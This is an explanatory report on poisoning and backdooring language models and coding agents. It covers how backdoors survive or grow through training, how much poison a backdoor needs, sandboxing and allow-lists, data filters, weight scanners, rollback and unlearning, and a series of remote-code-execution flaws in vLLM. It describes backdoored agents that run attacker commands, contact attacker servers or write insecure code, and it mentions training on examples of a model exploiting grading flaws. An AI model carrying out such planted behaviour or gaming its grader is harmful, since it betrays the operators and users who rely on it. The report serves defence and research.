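A backdoor planted through demonstrations can survive post-training when the behaviour is simpler. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used imitation chats to plant their gibberish backdoor, and some of their models still produced gibberish on nearly every triggered prompt after fine-tuning and preference training. Gibberish is simpler because almost any noise counts, whereas a download command must contain the exact web address. The format of an agent's commands may also affect whether a backdoor works. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes coding agents fine-tuned on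 poisoned demonstrations recorded in one programming tool. The attack succeeded less often when the agents used a different tool, probably because they had to write commands in a different form.

### What later training removes

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the later training stages had little effect on the backdoor. With the file path, the 4-billion-weight models went from 92.0% after fine-tuning to 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. This is likely because the practice tasks did not contain the trigger. If the agent never tried the attacker's command during training, the reward program could not penalise it.

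Post-training has removed backdoors whose behavior it happened to train against. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning examples that taught refusal made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, with an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training on harmless answers then disabled the backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues similarly found that their backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive post-training. Developers train models extensively to refuse such requests, but they have no reason to train them against an unknown web address.

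Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that the researchers in that study planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data rather than by slipping documents into a web crawl. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) says the earlier evidence on fine-tuning as a defence is mixed. That seems right, and a developer shouldn't count on ordinary post-training to remove a backdoor that the training wasn't designed to target.

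Reinforcement learning can even make a backdoor stronger, as Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on poisoned examples in which the model sent the user's question to an attacker's server and used the reply. Afterwards, the models contacted the server on no more than 0.2% of prompts. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on clean tasks and had the server return good answers. When a model contacted the server, it tended to earn a higher reward, so training made it do so more often. The rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of prompt used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other kinds.

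This attack depends on conditions that the developer can change. The model must have internet access during training, and the attacker's server must stay online. The planted behavior also has to be strong enough to appear occasionally, since the same training failed to amplify it in a model fine-tuned with less poisoned data. Because the attack began in fine-tuning, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would amplify a backdoor from pretraining. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the planted command didn't help the agent complete its tasks, so there was no reason for training to reinforce it.

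Hu and colleagues' post-training was also brief. For the largest model, it took about 17 hours on at most eight processors, compared with four and a half days on 16 processors for pretraining. Commercial developers train their agents on far more than the study's 200 short tasks, and the extra training might or might not weaken a planted command. The study also left out midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which many developers give extra weight to high-quality data.

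### How much poison a complex behaviour needs

Getting 500,000 documents into a corpus would take a lot of work. An attacker who relied on comments on other people's web pages would have to post 12 to 14 million of them, based on the survival estimate by Graf and colleagues. Hu and colleagues therefore tried smaller amounts of poison in the 4-billion-weight model, using the rare string and documents that stated the rule. Each row below describes a single model.

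| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Requests with the command in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

At the lowest amount, the command appeared on about 14 of 1,000 requests and in roughly 22 of 32,000 tries. It never appeared on the same requests without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real, though very weak. Hu and colleagues attribute the slightly better result with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 to chance.

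Another of their models, with 1.7 billion weights, reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents, while none of the three models of that size in the main experiment exceeded 9.4% with ten times as many. Its corpus was smaller, at 40 billion tokens, but poison made up 0.025% of it, a quarter of the share in the main experiment. The results vary too much between training runs to show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters more for this backdoor.

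The 2,500 documents held slightly more text than the 250 that produced gibberish, but the gibberish experiment stopped before post-training, which may explain part of the difference in results. Zhang, Rando and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they also used 100 billion tokens and measured gibberish after fine-tuning and preference training. Their attack worked with one million poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues used ten times as much poisoned text in the 50,000-document run, but their model produced the command on only 0.8% of requests. The complexity of the behaviour therefore probably explains much of the difference.

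They also trained five models with 250 poisoned documents each, and none produced the command after post-training. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so together they held about an eighth as much text as the 250 gibberish documents. Longer documents might have worked better, but the tests with more poison suggest the improvement would have been small.

The command needed far more poisoned documents than gibberish did, so a developer cannot apply a single danger threshold to every backdoor. The weak results with few poisoned documents also do not rule out a small-scale attack. The file path worked best in the 4-billion-weight models, but Hu and colleagues tested that combination only with 250 documents and with about 500,000. The smallest number that would work could be anywhere in between, and it might be lower in a larger model.

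They planted only a fixed command and did not test whether poisoned documents could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the machine it runs on, or to add subtle flaws to the code it writes. Those behaviours would probably require even more poisoned pretraining data. An attacker who can influence later training may have an easier route. In another experiment by Lai and colleagues, the attacker's server added insecure code to its answers during reinforcement learning, and the share of insecure code that Qwen3-8B wrote on new prompts rose from 6% to 72%.

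### Limiting what a deployed agent may do

Hu and colleagues recommend controlling the sources of training data, but they consider limits on the agent's actions more practical. A data filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, and an operator cannot remove ordinary file paths from the input without making the agent much less useful. But whatever the trigger, the attacker gains nothing until this agent runs a command, which ordinary software can restrict or block.

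Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its work requires. Suppose the travel company uses an agent to maintain its booking website. The agent's account might be able to read the server's logs and restart the booking program, but not open customers' payment records. A malicious script would run with the same permissions, so it could disrupt the website but could not steal the records unless it also bypassed those limits.

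Sandboxing means running the agent's commands in an isolated environment, such as a temporary virtual machine that the company deletes after each job. The isolation should include the network. If the sandbox allows connections only to a short list of approved addresses, the planted command cannot download the script. A sandbox with unrestricted internet access would protect the company's other machines but still let the script send out anything the agent could read.

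The company can also check each command before it runs. An allow-list permits only certain commands, such as those for reading logs. The company might also require an employee to approve riskier actions, or use a classifier, a program trained to recognise dangerous commands. These checks are more flexible than a sandbox, but approval and classifiers only work if the employee or the classifier recognises the attack. Many legitimate programs are installed by downloading and running a script, so a tired employee could easily approve the planted command during a setup job.

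Lai and colleagues found that general-purpose safety checks missed their attack. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, but none of the 13 contained a call to the attacker's server. They also had a language model look for suspicious behaviour, but even with their best instructions, only one of its 22 warnings was correct. They expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would have caught the calls. Checks on an agent should therefore examine which addresses it contacts and what it sends there, as well as whether its words are harmful.

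Restricting network connections is the best place to start, because both attacks needed the agent to reach a server that the attacker controlled. The restriction works even if no one knows the trigger or has found the poisoned data. It would help just as much if the backdoor were added at a later stage, for example through the poisoned datasets and model checkpoints that Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Trained to betray*. But an agent limited to a short list of approved addresses can't browse the web freely or install software from a new source. The list also has to be specific, since approving an entire public code-hosting site would let the agent fetch a script that an attacker had put there.

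Hu and colleagues did not test these defences on their poisoned agents. The defences should work well against a command that contacts an unknown server, but they offer much less protection when the harm is in the agent's ordinary output. A backdoored coding agent could write a program with a subtle security flaw without ever running a suspicious command or contacting a forbidden address. The travel company would then install the flawed program itself, unless a code review or security test found the flaw first.

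## Screening data for poison and repairing a poisoned model

Restricting what an agent can do leaves the backdoor in the model. To remove it, a developer must either filter out the poison before training or repair the model afterwards. NIST's AI profile recommends checking data and preparing to roll a model back, but gives no figures for how well either works. In recent experiments, filters caught between none and nearly all of the poison, depending on the data and the attack. Repairing a trained model is also unreliable. The surest remedy is to retrain without the poison, which is possible only if the developer kept the right records.

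### Four kinds of screening

Anomaly detection flags documents that differ from the rest of the corpus. It can look for rare words, or convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and flag documents whose embeddings are far from all the others. It can also flag text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. This works on gibberish, but fluent poison can look more normal than real text. Zhang and colleagues found that the output of Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty material to AI crawlers, had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for ordinary pages from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus.

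Quality classifiers are small models that score how closely a page resembles pages the developer already considers good. The classifier used to build the DCLM-baseline corpus scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. The text probably scored well because most of it reads like technical documentation. Other stages of the DCLM-baseline pipeline, however, removed nearly all of the text.

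A developer can also use a language model as a judge, giving it each document and a list of things to look for. This is more flexible, but it costs more and depends on the model detecting the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested six language models on finding the defects in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the three human annotators.

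Provenance rules accept or reject a document based on its source, regardless of content. They suit Poison Fountain well because the service writes new text for every request. All 14 copies in the Common Crawl archive were different, so a list of known bad texts would miss the next one. A rule blocking the service's address would catch it, but only if the model's developer knows the address. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the online communities where people announce these tools. That would have missed 88.5% of the tool output in the archive, which consisted of 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap. No post in their collection had mentioned either site. Provenance rules also reject too much when a respectable website carries a poisoned comment, since the model's developer would have to discard the whole page or every comment.

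### Two filter tests with opposite results

An attacker can make each poisoned example look normal, but together the examples must teach the model a single wrong association. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that looks for the pattern these examples leave across a dataset of images paired with text.

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of bicycles with captions about apple trees. Each caption is fluent, but the most similar pictures in the dataset have captions about bicycles. TraceGuard detects this mismatch with a score for each example $i$:

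$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images most similar to image $i$ (the researchers used ten), $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the captions, and $\text{sim}$ measures how alike two captions are. A low score is suspicious. There are five other measures, including the same comparison in reverse, from similar captions to their images, and how often a short phrase recurs. The filter combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It then looks for a cutoff that separates examples with high counts from the rest, and uses unusual phrases shared by the suspicious examples to find others. It requires no information about the attack or the amount of poison.

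Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. It caught at least 90% of the poison in each. The next best at catching poison was VDC, a filter that checks whether images and text agree. It removed an average of 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. TraceGuard did worse when the attacker knew how it worked. In one such attack, varying the wording of the poison cut the share caught to 12.7%.

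Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, found much weaker protection for text. They studied models fine-tuned on maths questions and answers from many contributors, one of whom is an attacker who wants the finished model to reveal the others' questions. In one model, 50 poisoned examples let the attacker recover 8.84% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%.

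To test defences, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 ordinary ones. They applied three anomaly detectors to the questions, the answers and both together, and also tried a language model as a judge, which made ten set-ups. Five caught no poison. The best detector overall examined only the answers. It caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the records it flagged were poisoned. The judge caught 4.1% of the poison. The researchers set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the records, roughly the true share of poison, which a real developer would not know.

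The difference probably comes more from the data and the attacks than from the quality of the filters. A filter can compare an image with its caption, and many of the attacks created a mismatch between the two. The poisoned maths records were ordinary, relevant text. Nobody appears to have adapted TraceGuard to plain text, and most of its measures need images.

Some fine-tuning poison may get past any filter that examines only the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such defences against one attack, and none stopped it consistently, not even a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) also found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions.

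### What the error rates mean for a large corpus

Suppose a corpus has $N$ = 100 million documents, of which $m$ = 2,500 contain poison. If a filter catches a share $r$ of the poison and wrongly removes a share $f$ of the clean documents, then

$$\text{poison left} = m(1-r) \qquad \text{clean documents lost} = f(N-m)$$

The table applies the rates from the two studies to this corpus. The shares of clean data lost in the last two rows are estimates based on the published precision and recall.

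| Filter | Poison caught | Clean data lost | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% | 40 | 5.4 million |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% | 1,330 | 23 million |
| Best text anomaly detector | 38.8% | About 1.3% | 1,530 | 1.3 million |
| Language model as judge | 4.1% | About 4.6% | 2,400 | 4.6 million |

At TraceGuard's rates, about 40 poisoned documents would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a gibberish backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. If the filter caught 90% instead, 250 would remain, enough to plant the backdoor in that experiment.

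Forty documents is a very optimistic estimate. The rates behind it come from image-text pairs or small fine-tuning sets, and nobody has shown that any filter achieves them on a corpus of web pages. The share of poison in this example is also far lower, at 0.0025%. When Li and colleagues varied the share in a separate test, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four levels they tried below 5%, and 5% is 2,000 times the share in this example.

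Losing clean documents is also a drawback. Removing 5.4% of a corpus at random might do little harm, but a filter that looks for unusual examples is likely to remove more from rare subjects and small languages. The developer also couldn't learn much from the removed documents about whether an attack had taken place, because only about one in 2,200 would contain poison. Even when there was no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data in single-source datasets and 20% in a mixed one.

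### Why testing a batch by itself can mislead

A developer might test a new batch of fine-tuning data by training a small model on it and looking for strange behaviour. In the experiment with obsolete bird names, Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples could strengthen a backdoor. In another experiment, they found that a batch can seem harmless until the developer combines it with other data.

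Researchers told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered 72% of Michael's questions on unrelated topics in German and answered everyone else in English. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, usually when both started from the same weights.

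When the researchers trained the model on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as with the extra data, it still never used German, so the longer training does not explain the result. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. In datasets of 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

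The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model exploiting flaws in how its work is graded, each with a system prompt asking for this. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of other questions under the same prompt, not much more than the 4.3% before this training. When the poisoned examples made up 20% of the data and normal answers the rest, the rate was 15.7%.

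The German answers usually appeared only when the clean data resembled the poison. Replacing the ordinary number lists with general instructions brought them back to zero. A developer should therefore test a suspicious batch after mixing it with a sample of the data it will join, especially data for the same task. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that reveal a batch's source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing. They haven't tested this as a defence, but removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the German answers in all nine set-ups they tried.

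These experiments involved only fine-tuning, and clean data does not strengthen every kind of poison. The attack that Draganov and colleagues studied depended on the share of poisoned examples, so adding clean data would weaken it. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in 10,000.

### Scanning a finished model

A buyer who never saw the training data can still examine the weights. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test how well this works. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

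The successful method was a simple search in which the researchers added one candidate trigger at a time to about 150 prompts and measured the attack success rate. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put it in the candidate pool themselves, along with about 24,000 random tokens, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real defender would have to guess both the trigger and its position. If the trigger could be any two tokens from that pool, there would be 576 million pairs, and testing each on 150 prompts would require more than 86 billion answers. The travel company would face a search at least that large for "copper lantern", and it would also have to think to check for hotel recommendations.

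Three other methods adjusted a string of text step by step to make the bad behaviour more likely. They found general jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's refusals without using the backdoor, but no planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which could warn a defender of tampering even if the trigger stays hidden.

Microsoft's scanner, which Matsuoka describes, looks for pieces of poisoned examples that a model may have memorised. It has the model generate text, finds strings that recur, and ranks them by how they affect the model's answers and internal attention. The user does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. In a test on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of them. The models in the evaluation had up to 14 billion weights, far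 fewer than the leading commercial ones.

The scanner can find only what the model reproduces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This case was especially hard because Microsoft's scanner is mainly for fixed triggers, and this trigger was a way of writing with no fixed words. But the file paths in the experiment by Hu and colleagues also varied, except for the company's name.

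It may be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic calculated from the weights alone. Part of the real trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In eight other models, trained with a penalty to counter the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still did at some individual places in the weights. The result is promising for small fine-tuned models, but a backdoor from pretraining could leave a different trace.

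Blocking a trigger that a scan has found may not make the model safe. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off the harmful behaviour in backdoored versions of two 7-billion-weight models. A filter that blocks the known phrase is still useful while the developer prepares a repair. A clean scan is even weaker evidence of safety, since all these methods can miss a backdoor.

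### Rolling back and retraining

Rollback is the fastest repair if a version of the model from before the poison exists. If the poison is in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the pretrained weights and repeat only the later stages. Poison in pretraining data is harder to roll back. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout pretraining, but poison from a web crawl is usually scattered through the whole run. In the 500-document runs by Souly and colleagues, gibberish began to appear about a fifth to a quarter of the way through, so returning to an earlier checkpoint would mean repeating at least three quarters of the training. Even that checkpoint would already have been trained on some poison, and the developer would have to remove the rest from the data before continuing.

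Starting again from scratch avoids that problem but costs more. A common rule estimates the computing needed to train a language model:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times T$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of training tokens. The model does about two arithmetic operations per weight to process each token, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For the largest model in the 250-document experiment, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens, this gives

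$$C \approx 6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.6 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

If one processor sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a plausible speed for a recent AI chip, 256 of them would finish in a little over two days. Many companies could afford that. The leading developers don't publish figures for their current models, but Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in 2023, and today's frontier runs have probably passed it. A run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 5,000 times as much computing and would take 100,000 of the same processors about a month, plus time for post-training and safety tests.

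Retraining also works only if the developer has found enough of the poison. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data teaches the new model the same trigger. In one of the attacks on TraceGuard, the filter caught 91.3% of the poison, but when Li and colleagues removed only those examples and trained a model on the rest, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing all the poison brought the rate down to 1.6%. Before a full training run, a developer should therefore train a small model on the cleaned data and test it with the known trigger. That test isn't conclusive, because larger models learn some backdoors more easily.

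### Further training and unlearning

Further training costs much less, but ordinary clean examples often leave a backdoor in place, as happened with the command-line agents. A developer who knows the trigger has a better chance of removing the backdoor, because they can write examples in which the trigger appears and the model behaves normally. Without that knowledge, the repair may only hide the problem. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier research in which further training on helpful and harmless answers removed misaligned behaviour from ordinary prompts, but the behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. More targeted methods may work better. Matsuoka cites experiments with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal calculations to provoke bad behaviour and train it to behave well anyway. In the models tested, this removed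 backdoors more effectively, even when the developers didn't know the trigger.

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. A privacy request usually identifies all the data to forget, but after a poisoning attack the developer may know only some of the poisoned data. Schoepf's method for this situation reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with 5.7% for an earlier method. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes an attempt to trace poisoned training data from a single test example that shows the bad behaviour, which would help a developer whose only evidence is one customer's complaint.

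Unlearning gives mixed results even when the developer has identified the poison. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on image classifiers and reports that their success depended heavily on the type of attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when forgetting 2,500 images but not 5,000. Language models are harder to repair because they have many more abilities that a repair could damage. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores unlearning as a way to remove triggers that nobody has identified. For now, unlearning is best used as a stopgap until the next full training run, with repeated tests for the known trigger and similar phrases.

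### The records a repair depends on

Suppose a customer tells the travel company that "copper lantern" makes its assistant recommend one hotel. Its engineers need to search the corpus for the phrase, trace the posts to the forum, find every model trained on them and choose a safe starting point for a repair. They can do this only if the company kept the following records:

| Record | What the engineers need it for |
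|---|---|
| A copy of each document, with its address, download date and hash | Finding the suspect posts and everything else from the same source |
| The filters and settings used to build the corpus | Rebuilding it in the same way without those posts |
| The documents used at each training step | Choosing a checkpoint from before the first suspect post |
| Checkpoints, with the training software's internal state | Resuming training from that point |
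| The source of each post-training example, including any model that wrote it | Finding poison that arrived through a supplier or another model |
| The data and parent model behind each released version | Deciding which products to withdraw and which are safe to restore |

Most of these take little space to store. An address, a date and a hash take up about 140 bytes per document, so the list for 100 million documents would fit in 14 gigabytes. A checkpoint with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the state needed to resume training is several times larger. The copies of the documents take the most space and may raise copyright or privacy problems. If the company keeps only the list, it can still exclude a whole forum from the next run, but it can't search old posts for a trigger it has just learned about.

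If the company uses language models to rewrite web pages before training, it should also record which original each new version came from. Otherwise a search for the forum's address would miss the rewritten posts. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may delete the poisoned data after training, so the company should keep the records where the people and programs handling the training data cannot change them.

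## Code that runs when a model is loaded: repeated fixes in vLLM

Loading a downloaded model can compromise the computer directly, because it may run program code that a stranger wrote. Unlike poisoned data, which causes harm through what a model writes or does, this code can cause harm before the model answers any questions, without anyone typing a trigger. Between December 2025 and June 2026, four vulnerabilities of this kind became public in vLLM, the open-source serving engine. The first three let a model's code run on servers whose operators had explicitly forbidden it.

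### How a model can contain code

A file in Python's pickle format is a list of instructions for rebuilding program objects. Most of the instructions create numbers, text or lists, but one imports a function by name and another calls it. Ordinary programs need both to recreate complicated objects. An attacker can use the same two instructions to call a function that runs system commands as soon as someone loads the file. PyTorch, the library that most developers use to train language models, saves weights in this format, and *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes pickle as the most popular format for pretrained models.

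PyTorch now restricts pickle by default. Its weights-only loader allows a fixed list of functions needed to rebuild weights and rejects any file that calls something else. vLLM used to load downloaded weights with this restriction off, a flaw recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025). vLLM's maintainers turned the restriction on, but three months later GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) reported that it didn't work in PyTorch before version 2.6.0, so operators who had installed the vLLM fix still had to update PyTorch.

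Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving instructions out. The format comes from Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models. A safetensors file starts with a description of each block of weights (its name, number type, shape and position), and the rest is numbers.

A model's weights are useless without code that combines them in the right order. For common designs, that code comes with vLLM or with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. The maker of a new design may instead put Python files in the model's repository, the online folder that holds its weights and settings. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including those of famous models such as DeepSeek-R1.

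A setting called trust_remote_code controls whether these files run. When it is off, which is the default, the software should refuse to run them, and a model that needs them will not load. When it is on, they run without a sandbox and with all the permissions of the user who started the program, so the model's author gets the same access as that user.

| Danger | Using safetensors | Turning trust_remote_code off |
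|---|---|---|
| Code hidden in the weights file | Prevents it | No effect |
| Python files in the repository | No effect | Prevents them from running, if the loading software respects the setting |
| A backdoor in the weights | No effect | No effect |

### Four flaws in vLLM

The auto_map entry in a Hugging Face model's settings file tells the loading software which Python class to use and where to find it. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448* describes a flaw in the part of vLLM that read the settings of one Nemotron model. It fetched this class and ran it without checking trust_remote_code, even if the class was in a different repository. An attacker could therefore publish a model that pointed to malicious code elsewhere, and a user who read every Python file in the model's own repository would find nothing wrong. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw, which NVD published on December 1, 2025. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015*,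 an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities that appears to describe the same flaw, adds that the faulty code was in a common loading path. Developers' own machines and automated test jobs were therefore at risk along with servers.

CVE-2026-22807 followed seven weeks later. At startup, vLLM read the auto_map entries to identify the model type and ran the code they pointed to, whatever the setting. The fault affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0, and OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 8.8. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026), the code ran before the server handled any requests, so an attacker did not need to be able to send one.

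The third flaw, CVE-2026-27893, became public in March 2026. Two of vLLM's own files, which add support for the Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5 models, use Transformers to load the component that handles images. Both files turned on trust_remote_code regardless of the operator's setting. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that these lines "survived both patches" because they were on different code paths. The flaw again scored 8.8, and version 0.18.0 fixed it.

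CVE-2026-41523, from June 2026, lets a model's author choose what vLLM imports when Python runs in optimized mode. It does not involve trust_remote_code. The settings of some text-classification models name an activation function, a small mathematical step that vLLM applies to the model's output. vLLM checks that the name belongs to a group of PyTorch's own modules, then imports the function by name. The check was written as an assert, a Python statement meant for catching mistakes during development. Python drops all assert statements in optimized mode, which removes the check.

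According to the vLLM advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM*, an attack requires the operator to load a malicious model, run Python in optimized mode, and use a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and scores them. These conditions explain the lower score of 7.5 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026). Version 0.22.0 has the fix.

### A second identifier for the third flaw

On May 28, 2026, two months after the third flaw became public, huntr published CVE-2026-4944. Huntr is a bug bounty platform for AI software and a CVE Numbering Authority. The new record is almost certainly a duplicate of CVE-2026-27893. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) lists the same two files and the same hardcoded setting, in version 0.14.1, which is within the range already given for CVE-2026-27893. Huntr reserved its identifier at 23:52 UTC on March 26. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) shows that GitHub published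 that record less than five minutes later.

No record seems to link the two, so the conclusion that they describe the same flaw rests on their similarity, but the later record describes no separate fault. A likely cause of the duplication is that someone reported the flaw through two channels. The person who found the assert flaw did this, filing it with huntr and then on GitHub, which vLLM prefers.

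The later record is also much worse. It gives the affected versions as everything up to "latest", names no fixed version, and classifies the flaw as path traversal, which means reaching files outside a permitted folder. Tools that merge duplicates usually rely on lists of aliases, and the list in OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) leaves out CVE-2026-4944. Other databases have passed the error on:

- Rapid7, which sells vulnerability scanners, has a separate entry for it.
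- Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944 vllm* (2026) is a new bug report that was still open in July, with no fixed version and no link to the earlier report.
- vuln.today's *vLLM CVE-2026-4944* (2026) contains software-generated advice that no patch exists, and suggests editing the two files by hand as a stopgap. Version 0.18.0 had fixed them two months before.

An operator who relies on such tools gets a warning that no update can clear, and may waste a day maintaining a private patch for a flaw that is already fixed. Dismissing the warning everywhere is also risky, because it is correct for servers still running an old version. The sensible course is to record CVE-2026-4944 as a duplicate, with 0.18.0 as the fixed version, and ask huntr to correct or withdraw its record.

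### Working out which flaws apply

Suppose the travel company runs three vLLM servers, on versions 0.13.0, 0.16.0 and 0.21.0. A version $v$ contains a flaw if

$$v_{\text{introduced}} \le v < v_{\text{fixed}}$$

The 2025 flaw is out of the picture, since all three servers are newer than 0.11.1. The three from 2026 give this result:

| Flaw | Versions | 0.13.0 | 0.16.0 | 0.21.0 | Condition, besides loading a malicious model |
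|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22807 | 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0 | Yes | No | No | None |
| CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 up to 0.18.0 | Yes | Yes | No | The model uses the Nemotron VL or Kimi K2.5 design |
| CVE-2026-41523 | All before 0.22.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Python runs in optimized mode and the model is a cross-encoder |

The server on 0.13.0 most urgently needs updating, because any malicious repository can take it over at startup. Updating it to 0.14.0 would fix one flaw and leave two. (Version 0.13.0 may not support Kimi K2.5, in which case only Nemotron VL matters for the second row, but the first row makes the update urgent either way.) The server on 0.16.0 is at risk from CVE-2026-27893 only if someone loads one of the two named designs from an untrusted source. If the server on 0.21.0 runs an ordinary chat model without optimized mode, none of the three flaws can be used against it,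 and its update can wait for routine maintenance. Updating all three servers to 0.22.0 or later removes every flaw in the table.

A scanner that takes CVE-2026-4944 literally would flag all three servers both before and after the update. It would correctly report the flaw in 0.13.0 and 0.16.0 but wrongly report it in 0.21.0. For all three, it would also wrongly report that no patch exists.

This comparison works only for vLLM's own releases. Red Hat sells products that include vLLM and patches its copies separately. For CVE-2026-27893, NVD lists Red Hat's repaired packages by long build numbers unrelated to 0.18.0, and Red Hat was still revising the list in mid-July. A company using these products has to check Red Hat's notices.

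### Why the fixes kept missing a path

In each of the first three flaws, some part of vLLM could run code from a repository without checking the operator's setting. Each fix repaired the reported location and left others. The SSDF advises searching for similar flaws after fixing one. Here, a plain text search for the setting's name would have found both hardcoded lines, which Huntr's record places in 0.14.1, the release right after the second fix.

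But a search covers only the code that exists when it is run, and vLLM changes fast. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* lists 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. A contributor who adds support for a model wants it to load and give the right answers, preferably on the day the model comes out. Hardcoding the setting to true makes the model more likely to load, and every test with the genuine model passes. Only a test with a hostile model would fail, and contributors have little reason to write one.

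A more durable repair is to load all repository code through one function that checks the setting, and to have the project's automated tests reject any change that bypasses it. The maintainers could also keep a harmless test repository whose code only records that it ran, try to load it through each supported model design with the setting off, and fail the test if the code runs. This would take some work to set up, but it would also cover designs added later.

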